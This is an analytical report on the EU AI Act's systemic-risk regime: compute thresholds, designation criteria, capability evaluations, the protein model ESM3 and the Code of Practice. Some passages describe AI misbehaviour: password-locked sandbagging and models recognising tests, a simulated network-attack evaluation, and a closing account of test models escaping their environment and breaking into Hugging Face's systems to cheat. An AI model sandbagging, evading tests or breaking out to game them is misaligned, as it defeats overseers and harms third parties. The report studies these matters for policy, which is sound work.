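In its latest count, from mid-2025, Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. They come from 12 developers, including Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. All but three (the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3) are mainly language models. Epoch AI describes only nine of the estimates as high-precision. It names another 22 models that are probably below the threshold but that it can't rule out.

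This is not a list of the models that the AI Act regulates, because some of the developers may not offer their models in the EU and one entry, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. The count treats versions built on the same large training run as one model, much as the Commission does.

The number has almost certainly grown since. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ in the following months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts a total of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028.

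The leading models now far exceed the threshold. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI now estimates it at 4.6 × 10²⁶. In December 2026, EconoTimes's *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* put the leading models at about 10²⁷, which may be too low. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the compute of the largest training runs has grown about 4.6-fold a year. Extending that trend from Grok-3 gives roughly 7 × 10²⁷ by December 2026, but leading developers rarely publish the figures needed to check either estimate.

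Even on the lower figure, the threshold has lost much of its original meaning. It was about half of GPT-4's training compute when negotiators agreed on it, and it is now about 1% of the compute used to train a leading model.

### Whether to change the figure

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by a delegated act, which normally takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still contains the 10²⁵ threshold, and no delegated act changing it appears to have followed by early December.

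The Commission has considered changing the compute threshold. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The Commission had lowered the priority of other items, including work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April, according to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one.

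Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models should rise as training runs grow, but one meant to identify every model with a certain dangerous ability should fall, because developers need less and less compute to reach that ability. Suppose an ability took 10²⁵ FLOP of training in 2023 and the requirement falls to a third each year. By 2026 a developer would need only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the present threshold would be 27 times too high to cover a model trained with that amount.

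Article 51(3) mentions both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Algorithmic improvements on their own are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because it makes larger training runs affordable. The definition of high-impact capabilities mostly settles which way the threshold should move. It compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the Act as written supports a higher threshold, even though a model just above 10²⁵ is more capable today than GPT-4 was in 2023.

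*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. A single increase would soon be out of date. Epoch AI's median projection is about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a range from about 10 if investment stalls to about 80 if it booms. That median is already above the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues recommend, and it rises to more than 200 by 2030. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, a fixed threshold set at the level of the largest run would be about 1% of the largest run three years later.

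Frequent changes to the threshold also cause problems. A company that plans a training run a year ahead needs to know which threshold will apply when the run ends. If the threshold rises, a company that has just built a compliance team for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP may no longer need that team. Raising the threshold would also release some providers from their obligations even though their models have not become any less dangerous.

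### The American dispute over 10²⁵

On 17 October 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, questioned the same number in a post on X headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He was attacking a draft federal safety bill that was circulating in Congress and that he said Anthropic had written. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. 24/7 Wall St. reproduced the post in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

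Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation on AI safety. According to EconoTimes, Sacks argued that a cutoff of 10²⁵ would impose costs that large laboratories could absorb more easily than smaller developers could. Neither outlet names the bill's sponsor or quotes its text, so it is unclear from their reports how heavy its duties would be or whether it exempts small companies.

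Sacks is right that 10²⁵ FLOP no longer marks the frontier, but his prediction about Silicon Valley is harder to support. Most startups build products on models that other companies trained, and many of the rest still can't afford the roughly $11 million that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs. He does say "eventually", which makes the claim more plausible, because computation keeps getting cheaper and a fixed threshold would cover smaller companies each year. Raising the threshold regularly, or setting it at 10²⁶ FLOP as American state laws already do, would address much of this objection.

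The competitive effect depends on the duties as well as the threshold. Compliance that costs $5 million a year adds almost half to the price of an $11 million training run but only 1% to that of a $500 million run. Publishing a short safety policy would cost either developer little. Supporters of a low threshold can also reply that DeepSeek built R1 with well under 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company that uses far less compute than the leading developers may still have a model that warrants testing.

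## Capability evaluations, reach and designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model as a systemic-risk model even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 51(1)(b), in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows this if the Commission decides that the model has capabilities or an impact "equivalent to" high-impact capabilities. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

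### The criteria in Annex XIII

The annex, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, has seven criteria:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens;
- (c) the training compute, or a combination of other signs of it, such as the estimated cost, time or energy use of training;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text or images, the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities for each kind, and specific types of data, such as biological sequences;
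- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use;
- (f) the model's reach, if this gives it a high impact on the internal market, as the Act presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU;
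- (g) the number of registered end-users.

The only number in the annex is the threshold of 10,000 business users. Carey also gives a figure of a million registered end-users, but the legal text sets no figure for them. Ten thousand is a low threshold in a union with more than 30 million businesses, since a model reaches it once about one business in 3,000 has an account. But the resulting presumption concerns only criterion (f), and to put the model in the class, the Commission must still find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities.

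The annex does not explain how to count users. Suppose five million pupils use the homework helper from the earlier example. The company that makes the helper is one registered customer of the model's provider, and the pupils are registered only with the helper. A literal count would add one business user and no end-users to the model's totals. A company that downloads the weights of an open model may not register with anyone. A model can therefore reach a large part of the population and still score low on both criteria (f) and (g).

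According to Carey, it is unclear whether the list in Annex XIII is exhaustive and how a regulator should weigh one criterion against another. The wording suggests that the list is exhaustive. In the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, the Commission designates models "on the basis of criteria set out in Annex XIII", and it can amend the annex by delegated act. It would have little need for that power if it could add criteria case by case. Whether the list is exhaustive may matter little in practice, because criterion (e) is broad enough to cover almost any evidence of what a model can do. An exhaustive list would mainly exclude other kinds of considerations, such as the provider's safety record.

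The Act does not assign weights to the criteria. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", and the Commission's answers on AI agents add that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". A provider therefore cannot work out whether its model qualifies for designation. For example, one model might have 12,000 business users and mediocre test results, while another has 300 business users and finds software flaws better than any rival. The annex would allow the Commission to designate either, both or neither.

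### From alert to designation

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts to the panel on 1 June 2026, for two-year terms. Their work includes model classification and evaluation methods. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Panel members may not work for a provider of AI models or systems or have a contract with one. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60. Once the AI Office has the complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to close it or take further steps, such as requesting information from the provider or evaluating the model. Neither the regulation nor Article 52 sets a deadline for a designation.

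Lack of evidence could be a bigger obstacle than the vote. The panel can ask for documents from a provider if a third of its members agree, but the AI Office may refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. This matters most for models below the compute threshold, whose providers usually have not notified the Commission.

A designated provider also has fewer ways to object than a provider above the threshold. Article 52(2), which lets a provider argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, applies only to models with high-impact capabilities under Article 51(1)(a). A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal, but it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. To argue that the original decision was wrong, it has to challenge it in the EU courts, normally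 within two months.

No designation under Article 51(1)(b) is publicly known as of early December 2026. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, so a designation should appear there. The Commission's announcement shows that the August decision on ChatGPT was a designation under the DSA and did not classify a model under the AI Act.

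There are two likely reasons why the Commission has made no designations. The leading models are all far above the compute threshold, so the Commission needs designation only for exceptions. The panel has also had little time. It held its second regular meeting, the first in person, on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

### How a capability evaluation works

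Most of the evidence for criterion (e) has to come from capability evaluations. The Commission can now gather some of it itself, because its powers include access to models for evaluation (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

Testers start with a threat, such as a criminal who uses a model to break into a company's network. They work out what the model would have to do for the threat to become real, then build a task they can score safely, such as taking over a simulated network isolated from real ones.

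Next, testers try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. They may give the model a command line and other tools, improve their instructions, let it try many times, or use a version that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. If they skip this step, a model that can do the task but refuses will look as harmless as one that cannot. Finally, they score the results and compare them with a cutoff, ideally chosen before the test.

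The UK government's AI Security Institute published results from a test of this kind in March 2026. It built a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and varied the number of tokens each model could use per attempt. In April the institute added results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

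| Model | Tokens per attempt | Average steps completed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, version of August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | 100 million | 22 |

With the same budget, the average number of steps completed rose almost sixfold in 18 months. Opus 4.6 completed about 60% more steps when its budget was increased tenfold, with no change to the model. The researchers saw no sign of a plateau, so an even larger budget would probably have raised the scores further. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts.

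Measured progress also depends on the unit used. The best single run in the March study completed 22 steps, or 69% of the total. The researchers estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%.

The simulated network also had no defenders, and the evaluation did not penalize the models for actions that would set off alarms. The results are therefore good evidence about attacks on poorly defended networks but weaker evidence about attacks on well-defended ones.

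### From a score to a legal class

The institute was measuring progress, not applying a legal cutoff. To use such a test under the AI Act, the Commission would have to set a cutoff relative to the most advanced models, because the Act compares models with those.

The Commission could decide that a model matches the most advanced one if it completes at least 80% as many steps. Under that rule, Opus 4.6 would have qualified in March, when it was the best model in the test. In April, a better model would have raised the cutoff to 17.6 steps, and Opus 4.6, with about 16, would have fallen below it two months after its release. A fixed cutoff of 15 steps would have kept both models in the class, but it would measure how dangerous a model is rather than how it ranks against others, which is the criterion in Article 3(64).

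In 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which shares the panel's secretariat with the AI Office, published external studies alongside its own study of compute thresholds. They cover how to identify high-impact capabilities, how to categorise general-purpose models and how to use reach as a criterion. These studies do not bind the Commission. Article 51(3) lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators to the classification rule by delegated act, but the Commission appears not to have done so.

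One way to turn many tests into a single measure comes from school examinations. Statisticians place test-takers and questions on the same scale and estimate the chance of a correct answer from the distance between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Here a is the model's ability and d is the difficulty of the question. The chance of a correct answer is 50% when a equals d, 88% when a is two units higher, and 12% when a is two units lower. Evaluators can then compare two models that took different tests, if enough other models took both.

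A common scale makes it easier to replace old tests with harder ones, but it also hides differences between a model's abilities. A model that excels at finding software flaws but is average at everything else would receive a moderate overall rating, although that one ability might be the reason to regulate it. A regulator who used a separate scale for each ability would catch that model, but would have to decide which abilities count and whether leading in one of them is enough to justify regulation.

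### The limits of test scores

Scores depend on effort, so whoever runs the test partly controls the result. A company that wants to avoid Article 55 benefits if its testers use few tokens and poor tools. The same company will want the highest possible scores for its advertising, so a regulator can at least compare the two sets of results. The compute threshold is less vulnerable to this problem because a provider cannot lower its compute total by testing the model badly.

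Small samples add uncertainty. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to about 65%. More attempts would narrow the range, but each one can use 100 million tokens.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated its existing cyber evaluations, meaning that its scores were too close to the maximum to be informative. A saturated test can still show that a model has an ability, but not which of two models has more of it. This is a particular problem for a law that compares models with the most advanced ones.

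More worryingly, a model may behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars once passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and ran the engine more cleanly. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about dangerous subjects incorrectly unless the user supplied a password, while keeping their scores on general tests. A provider could do this deliberately, or a model might do it without anyone intending it. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell test conversations from ordinary ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that can recognise a test could more easily hide an ability during it, though it will not necessarily do so.

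Capability evaluations mostly err by underestimating what a model can do. A model that completes an attack is clearly able to, but one that fails may have lacked the ability, had a small budget or a badly designed tool, or refused. Low scores are therefore weaker evidence for keeping a model out of the systemic-risk class than high scores are for putting it in.

A company also cannot use a capability test to find out before a training run whether it will have the extra duties, as it can with a compute estimate. Carey writes that a regulator can determine high-impact capabilities only after a model is on the market or developers have interacted with it. The part about the market overstates the delay, because a provider can test unfinished versions during training and the finished model before release.

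The AI Office is still collecting advice on evaluation methods. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. The workshop concerns models already classified as having systemic risk, but to designate more models, the Commission needs evidence about those not yet classified.

### ESM3

The hardest case for designation so far is ESM3, a family of protein models that cannot hold a conversation. The American company EvolutionaryScale introduced it in 2024. A user supplies part of the information about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function, and the model predicts the rest. This lets a researcher explore thousands of possible proteins on a computer before making any of them. Anyone can download an open version with 1.4 billion parameters. Versions with 7 billion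 and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's service, which has safety filters.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that providers of such models should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing a pathogen, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier.

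Help with only some steps of an attack can greatly increase its chance of success. In an invented example, an attacker with a one-in-two chance at each of seven steps would complete the whole attack about 0.8% of the time. A tool that raised the chance to three in four at four of those steps would raise the overall figure to about 4%, roughly five times as high. The increase matters less if another step is nearly impossible. If the attacker has only a one-in-1,000 chance of obtaining the materials and a laboratory, five times the original risk is still very small.

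Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, that they made no measurements, and that their chain treats practical barriers such as materials and laboratory access as a single step. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Their paper is a reasonable case for testing ESM3, but it does not establish how dangerous the model is.

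Even strong evidence that a model is dangerous might not be enough to designate it, because Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the protein model ESM3 is not meaningfully regulated at present. The Act requires "significant generality" and a wide range of distinct tasks, but it does not specify whether the tasks may all lie within one field. ESM3 can generate new sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fit a given structure, and annotate functions. These could be counted as distinct tasks or as several forms of one task, protein modelling.

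The preamble supports arguments both for and against treating ESM3 as a general-purpose model. Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision at scale, as having significant generality, and even the smallest ESM3 model exceeds that size. Recital 99, however, gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as its typical examples.

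The indicative test in the Commission's guidelines is that a general-purpose model was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission explains that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives such a wide range of abilities. Its examples of models outside the definition include one trained specifically to model weather patterns or physical systems.

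Qureshi and colleagues treat language as the only obstacle in this test because they put the training compute of the smallest ESM3 at 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That figure is almost certainly wrong, and it fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better. The paper's own numbers for the smallest version are 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens then gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a tenth of the 10²³ threshold. So the smallest version, which is open and worries the researchers most because anyone can run it without filters, probably fails both parts of the test, while the largest version fails only the language part.

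The best textual argument that a model limited to proteins can be general-purpose comes from Annex XIII, which mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. The legislature evidently expected the Commission to consider such data when designating models. But the words could also refer to a language model that reads genetic sequences as well as text, so the argument is not conclusive.

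*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier catalogue of risks, counts a model with broad uses within biology as general-purpose. Three of its authors also worked on the ESM3 paper, so it is not independent support. Its example is a model that writes treatment plans, which ESM3 cannot do.

If ESM3 did count as general-purpose, the Commission would still have to find its capabilities or impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities. ESM3 would not meet that test if the Commission compared it with the leading chatbots overall, because it can do almost nothing that they do, but it might if the comparison were limited to proteins. Criterion (d) supports the narrower comparison, since it refers to thresholds "for each modality", meaning each kind of input and output.

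Qureshi and colleagues offer four remedies, which could be combined. The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 under the present law. It could revise its guidelines to drop the language requirement, make an exception to it, or accept models that do many tasks within one field. The legislature could amend Article 51 so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose. Or the EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civil and military uses, though these controls do not currently list biological models.

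They consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and would prefer to combine it with new guidelines. The Commission would do better to revise the guidelines first because, although the guidelines do not bind the courts, a designation that contradicted them would give the provider a strong argument on appeal. Designation would also do little about the open version, because limiting access is a typical way to reduce this kind of risk and the provider cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

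New guidelines would also have a drawback. A test based on a single field could classify other protein tools, such as AlphaFold and RFdiffusion, and perhaps weather models, as general-purpose models. Their providers could then have to meet the documentation and copyright duties of Article 53, even if nobody thought the models dangerous.

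## The list of systemic risks in the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers of models in the systemic-risk class to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not name any. A provider relying only on the definition in Article 3(65) could not be sure whether it had to test its model for help with cyberattacks, for bias, or for both. The Code of Practice partly answers this question by listing four risks that every provider following its safety and security chapter must assess.

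*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four systemic risks in an appendix, after ten commitments on how to manage such risks. The Code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover the duties of all providers of general-purpose models. Because the appendix treats the four risks as systemic, a provider can start testing for them without first deciding what "specific to" means in the definition of systemic risk. The provider still has to apply that definition to any other risk.

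### From five types of risk to four

The appendix starts with five types of risk from Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It adds examples that providers must draw on when they look for risks. These include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to public mental health, damage to democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. They also include the environment, animal welfare and concentration of power, none of which the Act's definition or Recital 110 mentions.

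Whether a risk is systemic then depends on three "essential characteristics", which repeat the Act's definition without clarifying its ambiguities. The appendix adds six "contributing characteristics" but gives them no weights. A risk need not have all six, although cyber offence does.

| Contributing characteristic | Example from cyber offence |
|---|---|
| Grows with capabilities | Better models complete more steps of an attack |
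| Grows with reach | More users means more potential attackers |
| High velocity | An attack can spread before the victim repairs the flaw |
| Compounding or cascading | An attack on a power company can also shut down hospitals |
| Hard or impossible to reverse | Nobody can make stolen medical records secret again |
| Asymmetric impact | A few attackers can harm millions of people |

Discrimination in hiring is a weaker match. It grows with reach and is hard to undo for someone who has lost years of income, but it usually results from many separate decisions rather than from a single event. The cascading characteristic is the closest to systemic risk in finance, though it is optional in the Code.

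The appendix also lists possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 "propensities" (tendencies in a model's behaviour) and 13 other factors, such as access to tools and the way a provider releases the model. The propensities include discriminatory bias and hallucination. One of the other factors is the number of people who use a model through somebody else's product. The five million pupils who use the homework helper would therefore count here, although they might not under a literal reading of Annex XIII.

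The appendix ends with the four specified systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack or cause an accident with such weapons or materials, or makes the result much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
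- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, for example by deceiving them or by tailoring messages to each person.

According to the appendix, the four risks follow from the types, characteristics and sources of systemic risk, and take account of international approaches. The appendix does not explain why it includes these four and excludes others. The first three closely match dangers that Recital 110 lists as identified by international approaches, and the fourth overlaps with the recital's references to disinformation and democratic processes.

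### Cyber offence, step by step

A provider first writes a framework, a document describing how it will manage systemic risks. It must adopt the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before releasing the model in the EU.

The company first identifies the risks. It must include cyber offence, which is on the list, but it chooses the scenarios. One scenario might be a criminal group with little expertise using the model to break into a hospital network and encrypt the patient records for ransom.

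Next, the company analyses the risk. It gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as records of past ransomware attacks and the abilities of rival models. It then tests the model, perhaps on a simulated corporate network like the one the UK's AI Security Institute built, and works out how the model's abilities could lead to the harm in the scenario. Finally, it estimates the probability and severity of that harm, in numbers or words. One company might put the yearly chance of such an attack at 1–2% and the damage at €50–100 million, which gives an expected loss of €0.5–2 million. Another might call the risk "moderate". The Code accepts both estimates, even though they can't be compared.

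The company must also have decided how much risk it will accept. For each specified risk, it defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The framework describes the safeguards that each tier requires. The company in the example might choose these:

| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
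| 1 | Explain known methods of attack | Rules of use, basic monitoring |
| 2 | Complete the simulated attack in at least half of its attempts | Filters, and full access only for vetted security firms |
| 3 | Complete attacks on well-defended networks | No release until the company has developed new safeguards |

Suppose the model completes the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as Claude Mythos Preview did in the institute's test. That is below the 50% cutoff for tier 2. But with so few attempts, the true success rate could still be above 50%, and the Code requires a safety margin for weaknesses in the tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that attackers get around. A careful company would therefore treat the model as tier 2. The Code does not fix the cutoff or the size of the margin, so a less careful company could set the cutoff at 80% and conclude that its model was well below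 tier 2.

If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it continues to develop, sell or use the model. For cyber offence, it could filter requests, train the model to refuse some of them, or give network defenders access before the general public. It must also protect the model's weights from theft. Its defences must be able to stop at least a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and €1 million to spend. This security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

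By the time the model is on the market, the company must have sent the AI Office a report justifying its release. The report must include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends the main justification on time. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

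The company keeps monitoring the model after release, and it must give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. If criminals use the model to attack a hospital, the company must submit a first report soon after learning that its model was involved. It has two days if the attack causes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for any other serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death.

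### The dispute over fundamental rights

The drafters disagreed with many civil society organisations about what belonged on the list. Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension during the negotiations over whether the Code should focus on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms such as discrimination, which may already affect many vulnerable people. Including those harms would have made it harder for providers to predict their costs.

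Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* says that the Code had two categories of risk from the first draft, and that the third draft changed the second category from "additional" to "optional". The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, and interested parties had until 30 March to comment, according to BEUC's *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025). *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) objects that this draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights, as well as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

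*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen, makes the more technical objection that the draft confused the criteria for classifying a model with the risks that its provider must then assess. Article 3(65) makes high-impact capabilities part of the definition of systemic risk, so the objection is better as a proposal for changing the law than as a reading of it. A different law could select companies by the capabilities of their models and then require them to examine every large-scale harm, including harms that weaker models also cause.

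The drafters gave a different reason. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), quotes their view that these risks are "better addressed" by other rules, such as the GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act's chapters on systems. CDT replies that those laws leave gaps, and it is right about at least some of them. The rules for high-risk systems will cover a biased recruitment tool but not the homework helper, and the DSA's systemic-risk duties apply only to very large services. CDT also cites research in which larger models understood an American dialect better but showed more hidden prejudice against its speakers. If that pattern is common, some discrimination could count as specific to advanced models even under the stricter readings of the definition.

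The final Code dropped the optional category but did not add fundamental rights to the list of specified risks. They appear in that list only in the description of harmful manipulation. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights organisation WITNESS called the final Code more balanced than the drafts, but remained concerned that the drafters had put companies' interests ahead of its requests for stronger protection.

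Measure 2.1 may bring the omitted risks back into the assessment. Besides the four specified risks, a provider must look for others by compiling a list based on the five types, analysing the characteristics and sources of each risk, and deciding which are systemic. The provider must consider discrimination, because non-discrimination is among the examples it has to draw on, but it can conclude from the evidence that older models are just as biased and leave discrimination out of the rest of its assessment. Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers and the AI Office will give such risks much attention in practice.

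The provider must describe this process in its report to the AI Office, so the regulator could see a weak reason for leaving out discrimination. If the provider decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, nearly all the same steps apply as for cyber offence. The main difference is that the provider may use other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk.

### Signatories and refusals

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the smaller signatories, such as the French company Pleias, are not known to have a model with systemic risk. The safety chapter does not apply to companies without such a model.

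Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter of the Code, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. According to TechInformed, xAI criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach", while Meta refused to sign any of it and said that the Code set Europe "down the wrong path". No Chinese developer was on the list of signatories either.

Refusing to sign the Code does not release a company from Article 55. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the compute threshold, so Meta has the same legal duties for it as Google has for its leading models. The Code's list of four specified risks does not itself bind Meta, but Meta would have trouble explaining why it had not tested for one of them. Signing does not fully protect a company either, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

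### Who decides what counts as a systemic risk

Carey objects that the legislature left the meaning of systemic risk to others, including the companies that create the risk. More than a thousand interested parties took part in drafting the Code, among them the developers it regulates. Carey expects developers to use their technical expertise to narrow the concept to risks they can measure and model, and sees the third draft's treatment of fundamental rights as an example. He also warns that an industry can use a code of practice to develop its own morality, as a study of online gambling found.

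However, the developers did not write the Code. In a statement in *AI Act Documents*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter describe themselves as independent experts appointed by the Commission. *Regulating emerging technologies*, a study of the drafting process, found that smaller firms preferred legal certainty, while large and influential developers often preferred uncertainty. This gives Carey's worry some support, since vague duties give more latitude to companies that can afford to argue about them.

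Carey's objection applies better to the finished Code than to its drafting. In the cyber offence example, the company chose the scenario, the cutoff for each tier and the safety margin, and then decided whether its own model was acceptable. The list limits only the first step, by requiring the company to consider cyber offence.

Palumbo is more concerned about political legitimacy. He calls the providers' powers "quasi-regulatory" because companies have to interpret and balance values that voters and parties disagree about. For example, a provider that wants to reduce harmful manipulation might train its model to refuse requests for personalised political advertising. This could protect voters from deception, but it would take a campaigning tool away from small parties that cannot afford consultants. In a democracy, a legislature would normally make that choice, and it would have no commercial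 interest in the result.

The best reply to both is that providers do not make the final decision. The AI Office receives their frameworks and reports with almost no redactions, and can test the models itself. If one company sets its cutoff at 50% and another at 80%, officials can see both, ask the second company to justify the difference, and use the Commission's enforcement powers if it cannot.

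These powers address Carey's concern better than Palumbo's. If the AI Office overrules a provider on political advertising, the decision moves from a company to an executive body, but still not to a legislature. Palumbo also worries that public and private decisions may become so mixed that outsiders cannot tell who made them. This could happen in the signatories' taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and where providers discuss how to apply the Code. Outsiders will learn little from the reports, because providers have to publish only summaries, and only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

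The European Commission has begun to publish more detailed advice. Its October report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), includes a checklist for dividing responsibility for systemic risk within a company. Such advice reduces providers' discretion, but the report covers who should manage a risk, not how much risk is too much.

The reply also depends on whether the AI Office has enough staff to use its powers. The unit responsible for enforcement has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In a recent open letter, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other organisations point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including figures for compute and evaluation results.

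### Enforcement since August 2026

According to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, the AI Office's first formal requests for information on 24 August showed that it expected companies to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply with all three chapters. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers, which give it some information that does not come from the companies it supervises.

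In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Uuk, citing the news outlet Rapporteur, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These are requests for information, not findings that either company broke the law, but the Commission can use the answers to check the providers' own accounts of their risks against what has happened.

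### The Hugging Face incident and unreleased models

The best-known of these incidents happened in July 2026, shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Models that OpenAI was testing left their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Stan reports that OpenAI confirmed the involvement of two models, including its flagship, Sol, and that they broke in to cheat on the test.

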